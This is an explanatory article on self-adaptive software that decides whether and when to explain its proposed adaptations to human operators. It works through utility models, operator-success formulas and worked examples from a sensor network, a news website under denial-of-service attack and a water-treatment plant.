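# When explaining has a price: self-adaptive systems that plan whether and when to explain to their operators

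## Explanation as an action with a cost

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs to keep meeting its goals. For example, a cloud service may start extra servers when traffic rises, and a mobile robot may replan its route around an obstacle. Engineers developed such systems largely to avoid human supervision, which is slow and expensive. But many of these systems still depend on an operator, a person who supervises the system, carries out tasks for it or can overrule it.

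An operator who does not know why the system proposes a change may carry it out badly, or reject it for no good reason. An explanation can help, but it takes time and disrupts the operator's work. From 2020 onwards, David Garlan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues published planners that treat explaining as one of the actions the system can take. These planners include an explanation only when its expected benefit outweighs the time and disruption.

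### The adaptation loop

Most self-adaptive systems follow a loop of four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In a house's heating system, for example, a controller reads the room temperature, the weather forecast and the price of electricity (monitor). It predicts from these that the living room will be too cold by morning (analyse). It compares starting the heat pump now with switching on an electric heater at six o'clock (plan), and sends the command to the chosen device (execute). All four functions draw on shared knowledge, such as how fast the house loses heat. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the managed system, here the pump, heater and radiators, from the managing system, the controller that contains the loop.

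The planner chooses among tactics and strategies, terms that come from the language Stitch. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) extended Stitch to cover people. A tactic is a single adaptation step with a condition under which it applies, an action, an intended effect, a cost, and a delay before the effect shows. For example, the tactic of starting the heat pump requires a pump in working order, warms the room, uses electricity that costs money, and may take an hour to have a noticeable effect. A strategy joins tactics into a tree of conditions and waiting times, e.g. start the pump, wait an hour, and switch on the electric heater if the room is still cold. When a tactic calls on a person, its action is a message ("please light the wood stove"), and its effect depends on what the person does.

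To compare strategies the planner needs a single scale, which is utility. For a service that collects data from networks of sensors, Cámara and colleagues used

U = 0.8 × (r / r_max) + 0.2 × (1 − n / n_max)

where r is the number of data requests processed per second and n the number of active processing machines. The left-hand term rewards speed and the right-hand term rewards low running cost. The weights make speed the main concern. Utility accrues at every time step, and the planner ranks strategies by the total it can expect by the end of the period. A slow tactic therefore loses utility even when it works, because the system runs in a poor state until the effect arrives. The same holds for anything that holds a tactic up, including an explanation.

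### In the loop and on the loop

Cámara and colleagues distinguish humans who act as sensors (reporting something that instruments miss), humans who contribute to the decision, and humans who carry out the change. An operator *in the loop* carries out or approves a step that does not happen without them, like the householder who lights the stove. An operator *on the loop* watches while the system acts and may overrule it, like the householder who sees on a phone that the heat pump is about to start and can cancel. Usage varies, however. The survey by Li and colleagues also uses "human-on-the-loop" for learning user preferences and for sharing tasks between people and machines.

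The purpose of an explanation depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. With an operator in the loop, the task stays undone, so the explanation should make the person more likely to do it, and to do it well. When the operator is on the loop, the system's own choice goes ahead by default, and the explanation has to help the person tell whether that choice is sound or mistaken. Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason for explaining in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, because the operator may detect problems the system has no information about and needs to calibrate confidence in its decisions.

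### From output to tactic

In most research on self-explaining systems, the system explains behaviour it has already settled on. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and defined self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. The explanation may come alongside the behaviour, shortly after it, or much later during failure analysis. Only 24 of the studies met the definition, and many of those were concepts or early prototypes. They expect an ideal system to detect by itself when an event calls for an explanation, but their definition does not require the system to work out whether staying silent would be better.

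*Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, a project report by Garlan and Schmerl (2020), instead treats explanation as a tactic within an adaptation strategy. Like any other tactic, it then needs a specification of when it applies, what it does, what it costs and how long it takes. Its effect is unusual. Starting a heat pump changes the room directly, whereas an explanation changes what the operator knows or does and affects the managed system only through that person. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), accordingly describes an explanation by its impact on the operator's ability to take part effectively in the adaptation.

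When explanation is a planned action, the planner can also assign an expected utility to staying silent, an option that a system that always explains does not evaluate. The same explanation may be worth giving at noon but not during an emergency at midnight. The planner can also place an explanation before the task it concerns. This can change which task is best, because a task that an uninformed operator would probably fail may become worthwhile once the operator understands it.

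This flexibility requires an operator model, a set of assumptions about how likely the person is to attend, understand, agree and succeed, and how long all this takes. Unlike a system that explains every adaptation, a planner that weighs explanations needs these numbers because its choices depend on them.

### Three costs and three possible gains

An explanation has three costs that are useful to separate because they fall on different parties and have different remedies. The literature often treats them as one quantity.

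*Delay* harms the managed system, because the adaptation waits while the operator reads, and meanwhile the room gets colder or the website stays slow. *Attention* is the effort the operator spends taking in the message. Longer and more difficult texts take more of it, which leaves less for other alarms. *Interruption* is the harm to the operator's other work, which they have to break off and later find their place in again. It depends mostly on timing, so a short message at a bad time can do more harm than a long one at a quiet time. An operator with nothing else to do is almost never interrupted, but the delay is the same.

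Li and colleagues, in their work on operators who oversee the system, list another drawback, that a person may judge badly and stop a correct adaptation. This is better treated as lowering the benefit of involving the person, which it may even make negative, because it doesn't add to the time or effort that the message takes.

Explaining may improve understanding, task performance and compliance, meaning that the operator goes along with what the system proposes. A user study in a talk by Garlan (2021), *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, shows how far these gains can diverge. Participants saw a robot's planned route through a building and had to say whether it was the best route for them, given the prices they had received for travel time, collisions and intrusion into private rooms. The route was the best one in half of the 48 scenarios. A control group of 50 people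 saw only the plan and its expected results. Another 49 also saw an explanation of why the robot had rejected an alternative: the other path would save a minute, but that was not worth doubling the expected number of collisions from 0.2 to 0.4 and taking a very intrusive route.

People who received the explanation were 3.8 times more likely to judge correctly (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12), and their confidence rose by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. The 3.8 figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in percentages. The control group tended to agree with the robot, even when its plan did not suit them.

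People complied without any explanation but needed one to understand. If a designer rewards a planner only for agreement, silence will score well, since it has no cost and people mostly say yes. A good explanation of a bad plan should reduce compliance, so it would count as a failure under that reward. How a designer defines success therefore matters as much as the costs. The study measured correctness and confidence but assigned no cost to the time people spent reading.

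### How a planner computes the answer

The cases rest on a family of mathematical models, of which the simplest is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and, for each action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six squares. From one square the robot can go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in every situation. Rewards attach numbers to states and actions, so that each policy has an expected total reward. (Much of this literature says "strategy" for policy, which invites confusion with the adaptation strategies above.)

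A common way to find the best policy is value iteration. Let W(s) be the most reward that the system can expect from state s onwards. Then

W(s) = max over actions a of [ reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′) ]

that is, the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, for whichever action makes this sum largest. The computer works out the values with one step to go, then two, and so on. If "explain" is among the actions, the calculation treats it like any other. Its reward is negative or its delay long, and it leads with some probability to a state in which the operator is better informed.

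A stochastic game adds further players, who may cooperate or compete. In another example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator chooses a robot's direction and the robot then chooses its speed. Cámara and colleagues model the system as playing against its environment, which tries to minimize utility. Solving the game gives the expected utility that the system can guarantee whatever the environment does. The human workers are on the system's side and have no aims of their own, an assumption that Cámara and colleagues propose to relax in later work. In their published example, the environment only advances the clock, so it has no real choice to make.

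A probabilistic model checker does these calculations. In PRISM, the most common one in this line of work, the user writes a model and then a query in a formal language. The user can check whether a property holds ("is the probability of a failure within ten time units below 0.01?") or request the best policy ("how can the robot maximise its chance of reaching the goal while avoiding hazards?"). A companion tool, PRISM-games, handles stochastic games. In its standard mode the checker covers every reachable state of the model, whereas a simulation would sample only some of them. The results are only as good as the model, so if an engineer enters 0.9 as the operator's chance of success and the true figure is 0.6, the tool will return a plan suited to a more reliable operator. Cámara and colleagues took the costs and delays of tactics from expert knowledge or from field data on similar systems,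 and left experiments with live operators to future work.

### The basic rule

In the simplest case, the system needs the operator to do something, and can either ask at once or explain first and then ask. Let p0 be the chance of success without an explanation and p1 the chance once the operator has taken one in. Factors such as the operator's opportunity, willingness and capability to act lie behind both. Let q be the chance that the operator does take the explanation in, V the value of success, and C the sum of the costs of delay, attention and interruption. The expected utilities are:

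- ask at once: p0 × V
- explain, then ask: q × p1 × V + (1 − q) × p0 × V − C

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the condition under which explaining pays:

q(p1 − p0)V > C

This is the principle by which Cámara and colleagues select adaptation strategies, the highest expected utility, applied to a choice between two.

As an invented example, let p0 = 0.5, p1 = 0.7, V = 100 and C = 15. If q = 0.8, the explanation has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, which exceeds the cost, so the system should explain. If q = 0.7, the gain is 14, and it should not. The break-even point is q = 15 / 20 = 0.75. The decision therefore depends on whether the designer believes the operator reads eight messages in ten or seven, which few designers could know about a particular person on a particular night.

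The threshold also depends on the costs. Suppose the cost of 15 consists of 9 for delay, 2 for attention and 4 for interruption. If the system waits until the operator is idle, and waiting adds no cost, the interruption cost disappears, C falls to 11 and explaining is worthwhile from q = 0.55 upwards.

The rule compares only two options, but a real planner has more. At q = 0.8, explaining and then asking the operator is worth 51, and asking at once is worth 50. If an automatic tactic is worth 54, the system should use it and not involve the operator. If the tactic is worth 50.5, the planner chooses to explain and then ask, whereas it would choose the tactic if it could not explain.

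For an operator on the loop, p0 and p1 should stand for the chance of a correct judgement (letting a sound adaptation through or stopping a bad one), not the chance of agreement. Even then, using a single V is right only if both mistakes are equally serious, which is rarely true of missing a dangerous command in a chemical plant and needlessly halting a safe one.

The rule makes other simplifications. It counts the full cost even if the operator ignores the message, and assumes that a message that fails to get through does no harm. It treats success as all or nothing, and accounts for lost time only in C, leaving V unchanged. It also covers only one decision, although people remember what they learn. If one explanation raised the chance of success on three similar tasks, the gain at q = 0.7 would be 42 instead of 14, and a planner that considered only the current task would wrongly choose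 not to explain.

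## Calling on an operator, and explaining first: a sensor network and a news website

A planner needs an estimate of what the operator would do without an explanation to judge the value of giving one. Cámara and colleagues worked out how to make such an estimate in a study they presented in Florence in May 2015, though the system in that study did not explain anything. They wanted to know when a self-adaptive system should do a job itself and when it should give the job to a person, who might be stressed or badly trained. Existing frameworks could rank automated adaptations against each other, but as far as they knew, none could compare them with work by people who might fail. In 2020, Garlan's group added the option of explaining before asking, in a study of a news website that may be under attack.

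### Two ways to add a machine

The 2015 study uses the Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), a Critical Software product that collects readings from devices such as wind towers and solar panels. Processing machines request data from these devices and send it to a database. Each machine runs several small polling programs. After sending a request, a polling program can do nothing else until the device responds or a time limit expires, and these waits are the main reason the system slows down.

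When performance drops, DCAS can poll unresponsive devices less often, run more polling programs on the machines it has, or add a machine. The software makes the first two changes itself, but either the software or a person can add a machine, so Cámara and colleagues based their comparison on that step.

An operator who adds a machine first works out which devices need one. Some can go to machines that are already running, which then have to restart. For the rest, the operator sets up and starts a new machine. This is slow, but the operator can move existing devices around to make good use of all the hardware. The automatic version starts a preinstalled machine and attaches only new devices to it. In the model, the operator's tactic raises the rate by 150 data requests per second and the automatic tactic by 80. Both raise the running cost by one dollar an hour.

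Each tactic has its own strategy. The automatic strategy starts a machine and checks 10 seconds later whether every device has a machine. The operator strategy sends a text message to an operator who is on site and free, naming the machine to set up, and waits 50 seconds. If some devices still have no machine by then, the system uses the automatic tactic. This fallback strongly affects the results, because the system still gets an extra machine when the operator fails, only later.

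Fifty seconds is very little time for a person to do all this. Cámara and colleagues kept the effects of the tactics fixed for illustration, and the waiting times are best read as illustrative too.

### Opportunity, willingness and capability

The operator model has three groups of factors, which Cámara and colleagues adapted from a 2011 method by Eskins and Sanders for analysing computer security problems that involve people.

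*Opportunity* is whether the person can act now. For adding a machine, it depends on where the operator is and whether they are doing something else:

f_O = [on site] × [not busy]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. When f_O is 0, the tactic is unavailable, so the system does not message someone who is away or busy with another job.

*Willingness* covers passing conditions such as stress, fatigue and workload. The code uses only stress, s, on a scale from 0 to 10:

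f_W = (10 − s) / 10

*Capability* covers lasting attributes of the person. Here it depends on the level of training, t, which runs from 0 to 1:

- f_C = t / 3 if t is below 0.4
- f_C = t if t is from 0.4 to 0.8
- f_C = 1 if t is above 0.8

The chance that the operator succeeds is the product of willingness and capability:

p = f_C × f_W

For example, an operator with training 0.6 and stress 3 has a chance of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table gives the chance on either side of each of the two steps in the capability function.

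| Training | Capability | Chance at stress 0 | Chance at stress 5 | Chance at stress 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Raising an operator's training score from 0.39 to 0.40 triples the chance of success, whereas raising it from 0.38 to 0.39 adds a third of a percentage point. An operator with a score above 0.8 and no stress never fails. Cámara and colleagues describe these steps as a penalty for poor training and a reward for good training. They give no data on how real operators' success varies with training, and do not say how a running system would measure stress.

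Multiplying the two factors also assumes that stress reduces every operator's chance of success by the same proportion. At stress level 5, a novice and an expert are each half as likely to succeed as when they are calm, though in practice an expert might do a familiar job almost as well under stress. The product also doesn't distinguish an operator who declines the job from one who tries and fails. In the model, the system learns of either outcome only after the full delay, although a real operator who declined could say so at once and let the system move on.

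In Cámara and colleagues' code, the delay does not depend on the operator. A stressed beginner who succeeds takes exactly as long as a calm expert, although they mention at the start of their study that training and fatigue affect how long a task takes.

### The game, step by step

In the stochastic game, the system, with the operator on its side, takes turns with the environment. Each turn of the environment moves the clock forward by one unit, until the clock reaches 200. For the operator strategy, the system's side of the game goes as follows:

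1. If the operator is on site and free, and fewer machines are running than the maximum, the system can call on the operator. The model marks the operator as busy and starts a counter.
2. The counter goes up by one on each of the system's turns. Meanwhile the data rate stays where it was.
3. When the counter reaches the tactic's delay, chance decides the outcome. With probability p, the data rate and the number of machines go up. With probability 1 − p, neither changes, and the model records a failure. In both cases the operator is free again.
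4. After a failure, once the waiting period is over, the system starts the automatic tactic.

The automatic tactic has its own counter but no random outcome, because it always works in the model. But the tactic as written in Stitch can fail. It chooses one batch of new devices for one machine, and if there are more devices than the machine can take, some are left unassigned. The model therefore makes automation look somewhat more dependable than it is.

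On each of its turns the system collects the utility of its current state. The query to the model checker, in slightly simplified notation, is

⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ R max=? [ F t = 200 ]

It is a query for the highest total utility that the system's side ("sys") can guarantee by the time the clock reaches 200. Each turn can add at most 1 unit of utility, so a total of 112, for example, is a little over half the maximum. Cámara and colleagues ran the model checker separately for each point on a grid of training and stress levels, and at each point they picked whichever of the two strategies had the higher total.

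### What the calculation returned

The automatic strategy has a total utility of 112.75 at every point of the grid because it does not involve the operator. The operator strategy averages 114.66, but its utility is above 140 for a fully trained operator with no stress and below that of the automatic strategy for operators who are likely to fail. The operator strategy is better at 45.12% of the points, and choosing the better strategy at each point gives an average of 118.17.

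All of these are computed outcomes. No operator took part, and no one set up a machine.

The choices closely follow the capability function. The system never chooses the operator strategy when training is below 0.4, even without stress, or when stress is above 8. The more stressed the operator is, the more training they need to be the better choice.

These boundaries also let us estimate the break-even point for calling on the operator. With training just under 0.4 and no stress, the operator's chance of success is 0.13, and automation is better. At stress level 8, even the best-trained operator has a chance of only 0.2, failing about four times in five, but calling on them is still better. The break-even point therefore lies between 0.13 and 0.2.

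A success brings a total above 140, at least 27 more than automation, while a failure loses only the time until the fallback takes effect. The published averages imply that the operator strategy beats automation by about 12 on average where it is the better choice, and trails by only about 6.4 where it is the worse one. Cámara and colleagues write that at high stress the operator strategy "yields no utility", which, given these averages, can only mean that the operator adds nothing. If a failed attempt could do damage, for example by leaving restarted machines out of action, the break-even point would be higher.

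The benefit of choosing case by case is smaller than Cámara and colleagues report. They give an average improvement of 8.93, or 7.94% over the automatic strategy and 7.81% over the operator strategy. But 8.93 is the average gap between the better and the worse strategy at each point. Always automating is already the better strategy at more than half of the points, so choosing case by case gains nothing there. Switching from always automating to choosing case by case gains an average of 118.17 − 112.75 = 5.42, or 4.8%. Switching from always asking the operator gains 118.17 − 114.66 = 3.51, or 3.1%, and the reported 8.93 is the sum of these two gains.

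The 45.12% figure needs similar care. It is a share of grid points, and the grid gives untrained operators the same weight as experts. A plant that employs only trained operators would call on them more often. On the other hand, every run of the model starts with the operator on site and free, so the figure leaves out nights and busy periods when nobody is available.

A year later, Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016) extended their work in a book chapter, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*. They point out that training, attention and ability differ between people and change within the same person, and conclude that the decision to involve an operator should itself be adaptive. Their experiments vary the business preferences (what the system's owner cares about most) and how people take part, and the outcomes change with both. So even with a perfect model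 of the operator, the right choice may differ between companies.

### A news website that may be under attack

In all of this work, the system has no way to improve the operator's chances of success. If a person with training 0.35 is on duty, it can either ask them, with a low chance of success, or automate.

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers when a system should explain itself to its operator. (Some bibliographies give "Human-in-the-loop" instead of "Human-involved" in the title.) The paper's example is a news website that adapts to its traffic and may face a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot get through. The site can add servers, block suspicious addresses or make visitors prove that they are human, but each measure costs money or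 drives readers away. It may also be unclear whether the site is under attack, since a major news story can bring a similar rush of visitors.

This uncertainty makes the scenario useful for studying explanation. Suppose the system proposes to block a large group of addresses just as a big story breaks. An operator who sees only the proposal may think the software has mistaken readers for attackers. If the system also reports that most of these addresses have requested the same page hundreds of times a minute, the operator can see why it proposed the block and check the evidence.

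The planning methods for such attacks did not originally involve explanation. Abstracts on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer systems that interact with the physical world, describe two of them. One combines individual countermeasures into larger strategies and chooses among them by utility, so different businesses may respond differently to the same attack. The other accounts for possibly misleading measurements and lets the system take steps to reduce its uncertainty. Those steps use resources to improve the system's information, much as explaining uses time to improve the operator's.

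### What the explanation changes in the operator model

The news website study assumes that an explanation can make the person more likely to perform the task successfully, but delays their action because people need time to understand it. This summary of its assumptions comes from *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022), a paper on simulated copies of physical systems.

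In terms of the 2015 model, the explanation changes the operator's capability. Cámara and colleagues defined capability by fixed attributes such as training, which a message cannot alter, so the definition has to be broadened to include what the operator knows about the present situation, which can change within minutes. Capability also becomes specific to the task, since understanding why the system wants to block certain addresses does not make an operator better at restarting a server.

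Li and colleagues used PRISM-games, the tool from the 2015 study. Judging from the earlier game, the addition could be an "explain" action that starts its own counter. When the counter ran out, the model would mark the operator as informed. If the system then called on the operator, the chance of success would be p1 instead of p0.

The planner maximises the system's overall utility, so an explanation matters only if it affects that utility. If an operator would carry out the task correctly without understanding it, there is no reason to explain it.

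The delay could come from the time the system takes to generate the explanation, which Garlan and Schmerl mention, or from the time people need to comprehend it, which Zhang and colleagues mention. A designer can remove most of the wait for the software by having the system prepare explanations for likely attacks in advance, but reducing the operator's reading time requires a shorter or clearer message.

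### When the explanation is worth the delay

According to Garlan and Schmerl, the decision to explain depends on the operator's capability and the cost of the explanation. Neither their report nor the abstract by Li and colleagues gives the values at which the decision changes, but the assumptions are simple enough to work out what form that boundary must take.

The basic rule from the previous section subtracts a fixed cost for the explanation. When the cost is delay, it is more accurate to let the benefit shrink. Let L be the number of minutes for which a successful fix would still be useful if the system asked the operator at once, let d be the number of minutes the explanation takes, and let g be the utility that the fix brings per minute. To keep things simple, assume that the operator always takes the explanation in. The expected gains are:

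- ask at once: p0 × g × L
- explain, then ask: p1 × g × (L − d)

Explaining is better if

d / L < 1 − p0 / p1

The left side is the share of the useful time that the explanation takes. The right side depends only on the proportional increase in the operator's chance. If the explanation raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7, it may take up to 29% of the time. If it raises the chance from 0.9 to 0.95, the limit is 5%.

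The utility per minute, g, cancels out because a more severe attack raises the loss from each minute of delay and the value of a successful response by the same factor. So as long as losses build up evenly, the severity of an attack is no reason to skip the explanation, but a shortage of time is. With 50 useful minutes left, an explanation that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 is worthwhile even if it takes 14 minutes, but with 5 minutes left it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute and a half.

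An automatic response adds a third option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's fix would be useful for 50 minutes if the system asked for it at once, and that an explanation takes 5 minutes. The automatic response is certain to work and starts 10 minutes earlier than the operator's fix, so it is useful for 60 minutes, but it is only 40% as effective. Its value is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes of full benefit. The table compares three operators in the same unit.

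| Chance without and with explanation | Ask at once | Explain, then ask | Automate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 5 | 9 | 24 | automate |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 20 | 31.5 | 24 | explain, then ask |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 45 | 42.75 | 24 | ask at once |

The explanation doubles the weakest operator's chance of success, but the system should not give it because this operator is a poor choice even when informed. The strongest operator hardly needs it. Only the operator in the middle row should receive the explanation. Without it, the system would automate the job instead of giving it to that operator.

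The longer an explanation takes, the smaller this middle group becomes. If the explanation for the operator in the middle row took 20 minutes, explaining and then asking would be worth 0.7 × 30 = 21, and the system should automate. Explaining is worthwhile for this operator only if it takes no more than a little under 16 minutes. For the strongest operator, a 2-minute explanation would be worthwhile, because it would bring the total to 0.95 × 48 = 45.6, slightly more than asking at once.

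The steps in the 2015 capability function would make the pattern more abrupt, though it is unclear whether Li and colleagues kept that function. If an explanation has the same effect as an extra 0.1 on the training scale, and the operator has no stress, a person at 0.35 goes from a 0.12 chance of success to 0.45, and the explanation may use up to 74% of the useful time. A person at 0.5 goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and the limit is 17%. At 0.75 the limit rises to 25%, because the explanation takes the operator past the step at 0.8 and makes success certain. Above 0.8 the explanation has no effect on the chance of success, so a planner that used this function would never explain anything to a well-trained operator, however unusual the attack.

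Stress does not affect these limits if the explanation leaves it unchanged, because it reduces the chance with and without the explanation by the same factor, which cancels out in p0 / p1. The system is more likely to use automation instead of a stressed operator, but if it does call on them, the case for explaining first is as strong as for a calm operator.

### Effects on willingness

In practice, an explanation may well affect the operator's willingness. Zhang and colleagues observe that a system that plans ahead may choose an action that makes things worse for a while, and that without an explanation, people struggle to tell such a choice from a mistake. An operator who suspects a mistake may refuse a task they are able to do. The best reason to explain would then be to make the operator more willing, and a model in which explanation improves only the operator's ability to do the task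 would underestimate its value.

However, Zhang and colleagues warn that frequent explanations can annoy people, particularly when the system asks them to confirm even trivial decisions. They suggest working out in advance how much explanation each state of the system needs, and having the software adjust the amount as the state changes. In the 2015 model, annoyance would most naturally count as stress. The operator with training 0.6 and stress 3 has a 0.42 chance of success. If an explanation raises capability from 0.6 to 0.7 but also raises stress from 3 to 4, the chance is 0.7 × 0.6, which is still 0.42, so the explanation has taken time without making success more likely.

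## A plant operator who can overrule the controller

The news website's operator is in the loop and has to do the job, while an industrial plant's operator is usually on the loop and can overrule the controller. An explanation may then lead the plant operator to stop a correct change or allow an incorrect one.

Li and colleagues analysed this situation in their 2020 study of operators on the loop. The same four researchers extended the analysis in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and applied it to what they call a realistic industrial control system.

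Industry seems to prefer this arrangement. Practitioners cited in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) want people to supervise, because a person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck. They want supervision to prevent people from relying on automation when it is wrong (misuse) and rejecting it when it is right (disuse). When they listed opportunities that self-adaptation currently misses, autonomous operation came up ten times and human-machine interaction once.

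### The plant

Neither abstract names the plant, but it is probably SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a testbed in Singapore. In 2020, Sridhar Adepu was at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, whose iTrust centre runs SWaT.

SWaT is a small copy of a modern water treatment plant. The security company Kaspersky lists its six stages: taking in raw water, disinfecting it with chemicals, filtering it, removing chlorine with ultraviolet lamps, purifying it by reverse osmosis (forcing it through a very fine membrane), and cleaning the filters. The testbed also has industrial control computers and operator workstations. According to the software company MathWorks, it treats about 19 litres of water a minute, and iTrust offers recordings of its sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and other devices the controller commands) during normal operation and during attacks. An engineer could use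 these recordings to model how an attack affects the plant, but not how an operator judges a proposed change.

In a common type of attack, an intruder changes a sensor value so that the controller does something harmful, such as overfilling a tank. According to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a summary on a security research website, the project behind both papers deals with advanced persistent threats. These are skilled intruders who try to avoid notice and stay in a network long enough to learn which readings look normal.

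### Content, effect and cost

Li and colleagues characterise an explanation by its content, its effect and its cost, and the journal version keeps this definition. In simple notation:

e = (content, effect, cost)

Staying silent is then the option with no content, no effect and no cost.

The *content* is the information the message gives the operator. Both papers cover what kind of explanation to give as well as whether to give one, so the planner may have several messages to compare.

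The *effect* is the change in the operator. For someone who can only accept or overrule a change, the effect comes down to two probabilities:

- h is the chance that the operator overrules a mistaken change.
- f is the chance that the operator overrules a sound one.

A single number for the operator's success would not separate stopping bad changes from allowing good ones. An operator who becomes suspicious of everything will stop more of both.

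The *cost* in the calculations below consists of the delay and the operator's time and effort. Both papers also list bad judgement as a cost, but h and f already account for it.

The same project also developed a way to shorten explanations so that the operator has less to take in. SoS-VO describes a combination of statistical methods that finds the factors that most influenced the choice of plan. In a plant under attack, however, shortening the explanation this way could remove the most useful content. If the controller acted on a false level reading and ignored a flow meter that contradicted it, the shortened explanation would leave out the flow meter because it had no influence on the choice.

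### One decision, step by step

Suppose the raw-water tank has a level sensor, an inlet valve and a pump that sends water to the next stage. The example is invented, apart from the flow rate.

1. The level sensor shows an almost empty tank. The controller proposes to open the valve and stop the pump.
2. The planner estimates b, the chance that this change is mistaken. The reading may be true, or an attacker may have replaced it while the tank is almost full.
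3. The planner compares silence with each available explanation. If it chooses to explain, the controller holds the change back while the operator reads.
4. The operator lets the change go ahead or overrules it.
5. If the reading was true, the change refills the tank, whereas overruling it lets the tank run dry and stops the plant. If the reading was false, the change floods the pump room, and overruling it prevents the flood.

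Delaying the change does harm only if the change is correct. At 19 litres a minute, a tank with 57 litres left runs dry in three minutes, so a four-minute explanation would come too late. If the tank is actually full, the delay does no harm because the valve stays closed.

The controller could instead go ahead while the operator reads. Correct changes would then take effect immediately, but mistaken ones would run until the operator stopped them, and a tank with room for another 57 litres would overflow in three minutes. The better arrangement depends on whether delaying a correct change or running a mistaken one does more damage in those minutes.

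### When an explanation does harm

Here the single value V of the basic rule has to give way to two values, one for each error. Let D be the damage when a mistaken change goes ahead, and S the loss when the operator stops a sound one. The expected loss from errors is

b(1 − h)D + (1 − b)fS

If an explanation changes h from h0 to h1 and f from f0 to f1, and costs C, it is worth giving when

b(h1 − h0)D − (1 − b)(f1 − f0)S > C

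The first term is the value of catching more mistaken changes. The second is the loss from stopping more sound changes, which becomes a gain if the explanation makes the operator stop fewer of them.

Suppose 5% of proposed changes are mistaken, D is 400 and S is 40. The planner can choose from three messages. The *evidence* message shows the level reading next to the flow meter readings, so that the operator can check whether they agree. The *alarm* message mentions that attackers have falsified such readings elsewhere, but gives the operator nothing to check. The *reassurance* message repeats the level reading and adds that the controller has handled hundreds of similar cases correctly. The table uses invented values for h and f to show how the operator might react to each message, and leaves out the effort of reading it.

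| Message | h | f | Changes accepted | Correct judgements | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 89.0% | 87.0% | 17.8 |
| Evidence | 0.70 | 0.05 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 7.9 |
| Alarm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 68.5% | 69.5% | 19.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.10 | 0.02 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 18.8 |

Without any operator the expected loss would be 20, so even an operator who receives no explanation is of some use.

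The alarm message doubles the operator's chance of catching a mistaken change, but the plant does worse than with no message because the operator now stops 30% of sound changes, which are 19 times as common as mistaken ones. Li and colleagues warn about this kind of wrong override. If we ignore reading time, the alarm message breaks even when 6.25% of changes are mistaken. If a credible warning of an attack raised b to 10%, the same message would reduce the expected loss by 4.8.

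The reassurance message does harm in the opposite way. It nearly eliminates wrong overrides, but the operator also stops noticing the mistakes that matter.

Designers of ordinary software face similar problems. In its guidance on explaining individual AI decisions, Microsoft warns that too much information can overwhelm users and that an explanation can make a system look more capable than it is. When the system is unsure of a decision, Microsoft advises telling the user about the uncertainty instead of explaining the decision. In the plant, for example, a message that the level sensor and flow meter readings don't match would probably help the operator more than a reason for opening the valve.

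### When silence does harm

Suppose now that the planner can choose only between the evidence message and silence, and that the message costs 5. Before this cost, the gain from the message is

160b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + 158b

The break-even point is b = 1.9%. If 5% of changes are mistaken, the gain is 9.9 and the planner should explain. But the planner has to rely on its own estimate of b. If it estimates 0.5% when the true rate is 5%, it calculates a gain of 2.8 and does not explain, and the plant loses an average of 4.9 per decision.

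An attacker who makes false readings look ordinary can keep this estimate low. The same false reading then causes the controller to open the valve and the planner to leave the action unexplained. Without an explanation during such an attack, the operator has a 30% chance of preventing the flood instead of 70%, which raises the expected damage by 0.4 × 400 = 160. A designer could limit the problem by setting a minimum for b that no sensor reading can lower. In this example, a minimum of 2% would be just high enough for the planner to explain.

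All this assumes that the operator can notice the attack. Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* points out that many process sensors lack meaningful authentication, so a wrong value can cross a well-protected network and appear on the operator's screen as if it were genuine. Roxey's *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen* contrasts an operator with a dead screen, who slows down, inspects the plant in person and phones a colleague, with one who sees false readings, feels sure of them and has no reason to check.

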